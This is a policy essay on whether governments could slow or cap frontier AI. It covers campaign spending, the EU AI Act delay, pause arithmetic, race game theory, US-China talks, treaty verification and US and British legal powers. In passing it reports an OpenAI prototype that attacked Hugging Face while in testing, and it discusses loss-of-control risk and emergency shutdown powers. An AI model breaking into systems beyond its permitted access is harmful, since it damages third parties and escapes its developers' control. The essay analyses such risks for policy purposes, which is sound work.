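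The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. They fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

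Leading the Future then did badly in November. The most it spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) puts the AI and cryptocurrency industries' combined spending at $250 million and finds that, in races where the money might have made a difference, most of it backed losing candidates. She warns that such groups can make themselves look more successful by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway, and Leading the Future did spend most of its general-election money on safe seats.

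An analysis that Mollman cites found that members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose than those who opposed them. Republicans supported data centres more and did very badly that year, which may explain much of the difference. But the industry seems to have noticed that its political spending wasn't working. Sam Altman said so in October, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the super PACs changing tactics after a backlash from both parties.

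The campaign record suggests that the industry's influence depends more on the investment it controls than on its donations. Politicians can refuse a donation, or even win votes by attacking the donor, but they would find it harder to give up the economic growth that the investment brings. Lobbying may still have more influence than campaign spending, since it often concerns details that voters never hear about.

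### Europe postpones its own rules

The European Union is a harder test of Lindblom's argument than the United States, because its politicians wanted to regulate AI and had already done so. The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Companies must manage the risks, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

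In September 2024, a month after the EU's AI Act came into force, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's competitiveness. He warned that Europe had fallen far behind the United States in technology, partly because of complicated rules, and noted that only four of the world's fifty largest technology companies were European. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the act's main duties. The European Commission refused at first, but that November it proposed a delay as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus.

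The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have applied, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed the deadline for most high-risk systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, it delayed the deadline by a year, to August 2028.

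The EU postponed some duties partly for competitiveness and partly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. Punishing firms before those standards existed would have been awkward. The retreat was also limited, since the EU kept its duties for the most capable general-purpose models and added a ban on apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. But the postponed duties were only ordinary regulation, and the hope of attracting AI investors was enough to make Europe hesitate, even though it had fewer of them to lose than the United States did. A cap on development would cost investors much more than record-keeping does, and they would probably resist it much harder.

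### What a one-year pause would have to achieve

Even a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe could justify a pause. Suppose a country halts advanced AI development for a year, and this lowers its national income by 1% that year but not afterwards. Suppose also that a catastrophe would end the country's income for good. Economists give future income less weight than present income. If they discount it at a yearly rate two percentage points above the growth rate, all the country's future income is worth about 50 times this year's. The pause would then make up for the lost income if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000.

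If the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by *p*, its expected benefit is 50*p* years of income and its cost is 0.01 years of income. The pause is therefore worth its cost only if *p* is greater than 0.0002, or one chance in 5,000.

Other assumptions move that threshold a long way.

| Assumption | Smallest cut in the chance of catastrophe that justifies the pause |
|---|---|
| Income is 1% lower for one year, then recovers | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |
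| The pause causes a recession, and income is 5% lower for one year | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| Income is 1% lower in every later year too | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| Income is 1% lower for one year, and the benefit is lives saved, at the value American officials use | About 0.007%, or 1 in 14,000 |

The last row uses a method that safety regulators already apply to roads and aircraft. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million. A loss of 1% of national income is about $900 per American, or roughly one fourteen-thousandth of $13 million.

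The main disagreement is therefore about whether the economy catches up after a pause. If it does, even people who think catastrophe very unlikely should accept a pause. If lost ideas compound, as opponents of a pause argue, a pause would have to reduce the danger fifty times as much to be worthwhile. On Evan Hubinger's estimate of the danger, taken as 10%, a pause would have to remove a five-hundredth of the danger if the economy catches up, and a tenth if lost ideas compound. Anyone who also counts the lives that faster medical progress might save, as Nick Bostrom does, will want a larger reduction. A pause may remove hardly any danger if nobody makes AI safer during it or if rivals keep developing AI.

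A leader facing an election could accept this arithmetic and still refuse to pause AI development. Opponents would quote the lost income from each quarter's statistics, but nobody could show that the pause had prevented a catastrophe. Nor can anyone measure how much a pause would lower the risk, so a reluctant leader can always find an expert whose estimate falls below the threshold.

Even a leader who would gladly lose office to save the country has a reason to hesitate, because a successor could end the pause. If a downturn six months in brings such a successor to power, the country will have suffered much of the economic damage for little gain in safety. Waiting until after the election avoids that problem, but another election is always coming. A leader who has just won a term of several years is in the best position to act, since the economy would have time to recover before voters judged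 the result.

### Profitable industries that governments have restricted

Voters may not punish a leader for losses that fall mainly on other people. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, and about four in ten adults own none. A renter who blames a new data centre nearby for a higher electricity bill might not mind much if AI companies lost a tenth of their value. Trump seems to have felt some pressure from such voters. In August 2026 he warned that places which refused data centres would end up "backwards and poor", but by October he was suggesting that companies pay residents a "dividend".

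The losses would still spread. Moody's, a financial research firm, estimated that the richest tenth of American households accounted for about half of all consumer spending in 2025. If those households felt poorer and spent less, waiters and builders who owned no shares could lose their jobs.

Governments have nonetheless restricted industries they relied on for money. In the early 1950s tobacco duty supplied more than a tenth of the British government's revenue. Researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but ministers moved slowly, and in 1954 the health minister, Iain Macleod, remarked privately that the welfare state was based on smoking. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965 and smoking in enclosed public places in 2007. Many governments have also raised tobacco taxes enough to discourage smoking while still bringing in money. In the United States the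 share of adults who smoke has fallen from about 42% in 1965 to roughly 10%.

Arguments about cost can delay a ban even after people have died, as happened with asbestos, a mineral once widely used in buildings to resist fire. Britain first regulated asbestos dust in factories in 1931 but didn't ban the last type until 1999. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later, partly because it thought the agency hadn't justified the cost. The agency didn't ban the last type still in use until 2024. By then lawsuits had driven most manufacturers out of business and builders had other materials, so a ban threatened very little investment.

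These cases show that Lindblom's obstacle can be overcome. But tobacco and asbestos had already killed many people, and restrictions took decades. Neither industry was ever the main reason investors expected the economy to grow, either.

A government could reduce the cost by capping only the largest training runs, which would let companies keep selling the models they already have. Demand for computing power is strong. CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 168% higher than a year before. But investors have paid high prices for AI shares because they expect much better models, so share prices could fall sharply under a narrow cap even if sales held up.

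## Whether a state will restrain its own developers while rivals continue

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Mike Johnson refused to slow AI development, arguing most often that China would take the lead. Chinese leaders can make the same argument about America. The strength of the argument depends on what leaders think the winner would get.

### The race as a game

Suppose two rival states can each race to build superintelligence or stop. Today's situation, in which neither has it, is worth 0 to each. A state that builds it alone gains 10, because it can dominate the other, and the state left behind loses 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gains and losses cancel out, but each state loses 2 through waste and tension.

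There is also a chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it and everyone dies, which counts as −100 for both states. The table gives one state's expected payoff under three beliefs about that chance. If the chance is 5%, for example, racing alone is worth 95% of 10 minus 5% of 100, which is 4.5.

| Outcome | No danger | 5% danger | 20% danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
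| This state races, the rival stops | 10 | 4.5 | −12 |
| This state stops, the rival races | −10 | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both race | −2 | −6.9 | −21.6 |

If there is no danger, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing earns 10 rather than 0 against a rival that stops, and −2 rather than −10 against a rival that races. Both states therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to stop is worth little because each side gains by breaking it, and a 5% danger doesn't change that incentive.

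If the danger is 20%, a state whose rival has stopped gets −12 by racing and 0 by stopping. With these payoffs, stopping becomes the better response to a rival that has stopped once the danger passes one in eleven, or about 9%. A leader who shared Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would be only just past that point. But a state whose rival is racing still does slightly better by racing, because the danger exists either way and racing gives it a chance of winning. Each side now wants to do whatever the other does, which makes this an assurance game.

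*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* found that two developers could race as hard after a frightening incident as before it, but its model assumed that someone would finish the race. Fear does much more to slow a race when both sides are able to stop.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's online companion, makes a similar argument without the numbers. It holds that no country would rush ahead if its leaders understood that winning the race would kill them. It suggests that people who expect cheating are picturing leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and it concedes that some state might gamble on those odds. The table is consistent with that concession. However, the companion treats disaster as close to certain, and few government leaders have said anything like that.

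Its example of North Korea is also only partly reassuring. North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know they would not survive the retaliation, but they did build the weapons in defiance of a treaty. Everyone also agrees about what a nuclear war would do, whereas a leader can still find respected scientists who think superintelligence would be controllable.

### How sure a state must be of its rival

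A government convinced of the danger can still refuse to stop because it doubts that its rival will stop too. At a 20% danger, stopping while the rival races leaves it 6.4 worse off than racing would (28 minus 21.6). Racing when the rival has stopped leaves it 12 worse off than stopping would. Stopping is therefore the better choice if the chance that the rival will stop is above 6.4 divided by 18.4, or about 35%. At a 10% danger the government would need to be 88% sure that the rival will stop, and at a 50% danger only 8%.

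Leaders who are terrified of AI would accept a rough agreement with patchy inspections, while leaders who are only worried would want near-proof that the rival is complying. Leaders would also need more confidence in the rival's compliance if they had a greater fear of being left behind. With the danger from AI put at 20%, the confidence needed would rise from 35% to 65% if being left behind counted as a loss of 50 instead of 10.

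These calculations assume that the danger is the same however many states are racing, but competition may make everyone more careless. If the danger were 30% with two states racing and still 20% with one, racing alongside the rival would be worth −31.4 and stopping alone −28, so a state should stop even if its rival continued. This is the strongest argument for stopping alone, though nobody can measure how much danger competition adds. A leader who thinks the rival's developers are more reckless than their own will conclude instead that their state should keep racing.

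States have occasionally imposed restrictions before others did. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans while much of the world went on using them, but substitutes were cheap. A government can also offer to do more if others do the same. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other rich countries made comparable cuts. They didn't, and the EU kept its target at 20%.

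Congress could meet Johnson's objection by passing the same kind of law for AI, one that caps training only after China has accepted the same cap and inspectors have confirmed it.

Inspection has made rivals trust each other before. Under the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. But the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to catch cheating often reveals secrets that would help an enemy in a war. An inspector sent to a data centre to check that nobody is training a forbidden model might also learn what the army uses the building for.

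### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time.

| Meeting | What they agreed on AI | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | Probably no more than to keep talking about guardrails | What the guardrails would be |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A regular dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side must tell the other |
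| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Minimum guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | What "minimum" means, and how either side would check |

Accounts of the Beijing meeting conflict. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to set up shared guardrails. But Trump told reporters on the flight home only that they had "talked about possibly working together", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). When the reporters asked what kind of guardrails he meant, he said "standard" ones. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also spoke of a discussion, The New Arab's *Trump says made 'fantastic trade deals' with Xi* reports. Trump had little reason to play down a deal he had made, so there probably wasn't one. Evidence of danger did help put AI on the agenda, though.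 After Anthropic warned that its Mythos model could be a cyber risk worldwide, American officials said before the trip that they would explore a regular channel on AI.

By September Bessent had proposed to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The summit endorsed a channel for incidents and, in the White House's words, a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), matches the American one almost word for word but still calls the technology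 AI.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel. The channel could still prevent a disaster. In July, Hugging Face went days without knowing who had attacked it. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might easily have mistaken a laboratory accident for an act of war. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for much the same purpose, but kept building nuclear weapons for more than twenty years afterward.

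In Shenzhen the leaders agreed on even less detail. The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an NBC interview in which Trump admitted that he and Xi had not defined it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The military pledge comes from Bessent, who said the next day that both sides had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so this pledge covers more kinds of force. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. An officer who approved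 a machine's list of targets in ten seconds might satisfy it. The pledge also covers only what armies do with AI, so developers remain free to make AI as capable as they can.

None of the three meetings produced a limit on training, capability or pace, or any right to inspect. Trump didn't want such limits. On the morning of the Washington summit, he posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", said China agreed, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

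In the game's terms, Trump acts like a leader who sees little or no danger. Such a leader would race even if he were certain his rival had stopped, so better inspections would not change his mind. Assurance that the other side has stopped becomes the obstacle only after leaders on both sides believe in the danger, and in 2026 at least one leader did not believe in it.

### What Xi said and what China did

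Hours after Trump's post, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said the two countries must ensure that AI development "is always under human control". He made the same appeal in Shenzhen, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi sounds willing to stop AI development if the United States does.

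He would have reason to sound like that even if he saw no danger, because China is behind, and a country that is behind gains when everyone agrees to slow down. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at around seven months, though it may have shrunk since. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores in December that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American models.

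China's conduct is therefore better evidence than Xi's speeches of whether it will restrain its developers, and that conduct doesn't look much like restraint. Since 2023 the Chinese government has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer chatbots to the public. The assessment is a kind of licence to release, which officials use largely to control political content. No known Chinese rule caps training, and a national plan from August 2025 aims for more than 70% uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027.

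China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg, Beijing pitches it to the developing world as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating. One of Xi's main requests in Washington was looser controls on chips. All this is consistent with a government that wants more AI, used more widely and kept under firm political control. Beijing could still privately fear superintelligence, since a worried government that expected America to race would act in much the same way.

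An offer that required China to give something up would be more informative. China could offer to cap its largest training runs for six months or to let foreign inspectors into one large data centre, and the United States could make either offer too.

### Chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, one rank below the company's best chip. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* lists that easing and China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths among the steps the two governments had taken to calm their dispute. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. The new measures also cover data centres outside China where Chinese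 customers rent computing power.

Controls like these can reduce how much of its lead America loses by restraining its own developers. A country that is seven months ahead can wait seven months without falling behind, provided its rival doesn't speed up. A three-month lead would just about cover the wait of up to 90 days in Dario Amodei's November plan, but not a one-year pause. American developers have accused Chinese ones of training on the outputs of American models. If they are right, a pause in America would slow China somewhat as well, and the lead would shrink more slowly.

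The same controls make a joint limit harder to reach. To Beijing, a government that withholds chips and then proposes a safety treaty looks as if it wants to lock in its lead. Pakistan, a member of China's new organisation, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Bessent gave such suspicions some support in his November interview, when he praised the agreement on military AI but also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

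China is developing its own chips to replace American ones. Bessent said it had ordered few H200s for this reason, though he thought it was many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States will lose its leverage, and inspectors will no longer be able to count Chinese chips from the sales records of a handful of foreign suppliers. Until then, the United States could offer chips in return for inspections. Neither government seems to have proposed such a trade in 2026, when they bargained mostly over tariffs, soybeans and rare earths.

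### What a limiting agreement would contain

Amodei told the Security Council that countries should first agree on things nobody could object to, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check each other's promises, and finally create a global alert system. Sam Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Amodei's sequence would let inspectors practise while little was at stake, but it would leave the hardest question, how much AI development to allow, until the end.

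Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, starts with that question. He imagines an agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap the compute anyone may use to train one AI. Officials can measure compute, as naval powers in 1922 could measure the tonnage and guns of each other's battleships. But he accepts that the cap wouldn't stop progress, because developers would keep finding better data and algorithms.

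Verification would have to show both that nobody was exceeding the cap and, later, that the world was ready to raise it. Inspectors could check the cap by counting chips and visiting data centres. Readiness is much harder to judge. The parties could ask a council of scientists whether AI had become safe enough, but a government might fear unemployment more than rogue machines, or be more willing to take risks than the council. They could also wait for a period without AI accidents. Finke points out that anyone who wanted to keep the cap could then cause an accident on purpose, and that years without accidents under a cap are little evidence of what would happen without one.

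Enforcement could work as it does in most treaties, through sanctions and complaints to the Security Council. Some researchers hope each country will also hold digital keys to the others' AI chips, so that any of them could halt training. Finke plans for a world without such keys, where a great power would keep its word mainly to protect its reputation. In the game above, that might be enough assurance for a leader who put the danger at 50%, but hardly for one who put it at 10%.

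Most proposals barely address how the agreement would end. Finke looked at eight earlier agreements, including the treaties on nuclear proliferation, missile defence and biological weapons, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how an unhappy member could leave. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear treaty in 2003.

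Finke's own design runs for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. A member could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

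The five-year term makes the agreement easier to sign but weaker. A company that expected the cap to lapse in year five would spend year four buying chips and improving its methods, a problem Finke sees with any fixed end date. Barnett and Scher, who think making AI safe could take decades, would find five years far too short. A leader who believes racing is suicidal should prefer a treaty that is hard to leave. Finke would drop the right to leave early if no country outside the agreement could realistically build frontier AI.

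### The danger of a preventive attack

Instead of racing or stopping, a state that expects to lose the race could attack the leader before it finishes. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how America might avoid provoking such an attack. Some strategists think that the first country with powerful AI could disarm its rivals, even those with nuclear weapons, and dictate terms to them permanently. Patell and Guest doubt this, because the leader would have to be confident of surviving whatever retaliation its rivals could still mount. But a rival government that believes its country's survival is at stake, even without proof, might risk nuclear war to stop the leader.

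The risk of war changes the payoffs even for leaders who dismiss the danger from AI itself. Suppose racing ahead alone has a payoff of 10 if there is no war and −60 if there is, and the chance of war is one in five. The expected payoff is then 80% of 10 minus 20% of 60, or −4, so stopping alongside the rival is better. With these numbers, the expected payoff of racing alone turns negative once the chance of war passes about 14%.

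It is uncertain whether the real chance is anywhere near that, and Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely. Judging by history, great powers rarely attack each other to stop a weapon. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied an attack on China's nuclear programme and sounded out Moscow, but the United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Countries have been more willing to attack weaker opponents, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

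Patell and Guest suggest that America could lower the risk by convincing its rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their existence. They call this a strategy of restraint, although it would limit how America used its power without limiting AI development. The simplest method is a public promise, but it is a weak one because an aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until it had an overwhelming lead and then break it. A sincere president might also be succeeded by an insincere one. Patell and Guest think reassurance could still work because rivals will be unsure whether total dominance is possible or whether America wants it, and may need only a little more confidence to hold back.

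Supporters of a ban fear military attack, but they also need the threat of it to enforce the ban. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* accepts that members might have to use military force against a country determined to build superintelligence, and cites the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. That strike did not resolve the dispute. By September 2026 the United States had gone to war with Iran, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz had fallen sharply. Such force might deter a small state from breaking a ban, but nobody could safely use it against China or the United States, the countries a ban most needs to bind.

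### What smaller powers can do

Some smaller countries control chips and equipment that the two leaders need. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the specialised memory used with them. Together these countries could slow frontier AI everywhere, but they are unlikely to do so against American wishes. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and the Dutch government blocked exports of ASML's best machines to China partly because the United States asked it to.

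Countries without such leverage can still start an agreement. In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began pressing the United Nations to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It took him ten years, and the treaty succeeded because the United States and the Soviet Union came to want it too. In 2017 smaller countries went ahead without the great powers and produced a treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether. It now has 95 signatories, and Finke notes that none of them has nuclear weapons.

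That risk applies to the idea British parliamentarians put to Andy Burnham in September, which was to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing". The G20 works by consensus, so one member can block a joint statement. The United States, which chairs the group in 2026, has already asked it not to govern AI, and Trump will be president throughout Britain's year. China might support a general text about human control, but that would commit it to very little.

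Britain also can't assume that the rest of the world wants AI to slow down. Many poorer countries worry more about missing out on AI, which is partly why China's organisation appeals to them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with peaceful nuclear power to countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons, and a limit on AI would probably need to offer access to safe systems to countries that accept it.

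A more realistic aim for 2027 is to work out the details that Trump and Xi left vague. Britain could propose a definition of an AI incident for their new channel, and its AI Security Institute could work with other countries on ways to inspect a data centre without exposing its secrets. Then, if something frightened both Washington and Beijing, they would have a definition and an inspection method ready, as governments had a trusted agency after Chernobyl.

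## Whether governments have the legal power and the means to restrain AI

Even if the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would have to enforce the limit on its own companies. Officials would need the legal authority to give the order, a workable definition of what they were forbidding, and enough expertise to tell whether a developer had obeyed. Neither the United States nor Britain had all three by December 2026, and some may get harder to obtain the longer they wait.

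### What a president could order alone

A president who wanted to stop an American company's training run would first look for an existing law. Export law allowed the Commerce Department to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June, but a company that trains a model in the United States with American staff exports nothing. The Defense Production Act lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Joe Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a much weaker measure than forbidding them. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

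Courts have stopped US presidents who acted without authority from Congress. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without Congress. In 2022 the Court held that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic importance, which would surely include a halt to frontier AI. A company might still obey an order for a few weeks while its lawyers challenged it in court. That could be enough in an emergency, but a restraint meant to last for years would need a firmer legal basis.

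### Getting a bill through Congress

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Each committee can rewrite the parts of the bill in its area or leave them alone. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face break-in, new language on containing models. The bill was still pending in Energy and Commerce in September.

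Even a popular bill can die after a committee approves it. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. It never reached the House floor, partly because Californians, including Speaker Nancy Pelosi, didn't want it to override their state's privacy law.

Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so the new Democratic majority will need Republican votes. In September, senators from both parties were preparing their own AI safety bill (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber (290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes). It overrode him once in his first term, in January 2021, on the annual defence bill. Members of both parties strongly want that bill to pass every year, so it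 may be the most promising place to put a limit on AI that the president opposes.

Every bill that hasn't passed expires when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors must start again.

### Washington against the states

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. On 11 December 2025, Trump tried to achieve something similar without Congress by signing an executive order. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some broadband grants from states with such laws, and asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the states' frontier AI laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down. The Supreme Court had made such challenges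 harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California pork law that affected farmers across the country.

Congress can preempt state laws, but AI bills have repeatedly lost support for trying to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI rules from a budget bill. A June 2026 draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged that its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

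The version introduced in July preempts less than the June draft. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The June draft would clearly have voided a state cap on training, but the July version might not, because a cap falls outside those three categories.

Federal preemption of state laws matters for restraint because only states have passed laws on frontier AI so far, and several of the leading developers have their headquarters in California. On 18 November, California published recommendations that included state baseline standards, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. A state's reach is limited, though, because a developer can train its models in a data centre elsewhere. Campaigners mostly want Congress to set a minimum that states may exceed. In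 a September letter to Senate leaders, Carson's group ARI (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked for binding federal standards that states could exceed.

### Two bills with a power to stop a model

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer sided with the campaigners on preemption in the outline of their SAFE AI Act, released on 19 November. Maloy is a Republican and the other two are Democrats. The table compares the outline with the FRONTIER Act as Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, before its November revisions. The table's sources are *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) and *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

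| | FRONTIER Act, July text | SAFE AI Act, November outline |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Published safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports | Safety frameworks, incident reports, more transparency |
| Outside testing | Yearly audits, and continuous assessment of the very largest developers by licensed private verifiers | Outside checks on developers' work |
| Power to stop a particular model | Yes, through emergency orders | Yes, when a model poses a serious and immediate danger |
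| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Civil penalties |
| State laws | Bars new state duties in three areas | States may go further |

Both proposals include a power to stop a particular model, the fourth step on the scale of measures. Their sponsors describe neither the third step, a licence that developers would need before training, nor a general pause or ban.

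Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, its release or its use inside the company developing it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and would need a written finding that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding and would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The developer could then challenge the order in a federal court in Washington.

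These powers would have covered the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face while still in testing. The bill also requires developers to report any loss of control, whereas California's law requires them to report one only if somebody is hurt. But the secretary could have stopped the prototype only after finding a present or impending risk that it would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In July, an official could reasonably have doubted that such a risk existed, because the damage was small and OpenAI had already shut the model down.

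The bill would also limit officials by making emergency orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Improvised measures such as the June export directive would be harder to justify. This limit should appeal to people who fear government control of AI, but those who want a strong response would need to check that the new power is broad enough to replace what the bill removes.

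A bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Bureau of AI objects that such proposals assume somebody will recognise an imminent catastrophe in time, and that nobody has tested the shutdown procedures.

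### Britain's easier path

A British prime minister with a Commons majority can pass almost any law. Parliament met on Saturday 12 April 2025 and, in a single day, gave ministers power over the country's last large blast furnaces because the Chinese owner was preparing to close them. In an emergency, ministers can also make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, although Parliament must approve them within seven days and they lapse after 30. Andy Burnham could therefore quickly get the legal power to stop a training run in Britain.

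Backbenchers have none of these advantages because the government controls most of the Commons timetable. It normally sets aside 13 Fridays in a session for private members' bills, and 20 MPs chosen by lottery get first claim on them. A bill introduced under the Ten Minute Rule, like Alex Sobel's, waits behind theirs. If MPs are still debating a bill when the day's business ends, its supporters need at least 100 MPs to force a vote, on a day when many are in their constituencies. If the debate hasn't started by then, one MP can block the bill by shouting "object". A bill that would spend public money also needs a resolution that only a minister can propose. Private members' bills that succeed usually have the government's help. In 1967, for example, ministers found extra time for David Steel's bill legalising abortion.

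Select committees can't pass laws, but ministers must reply to them, usually within two months. Two committees asked for new AI laws in autumn 2026.

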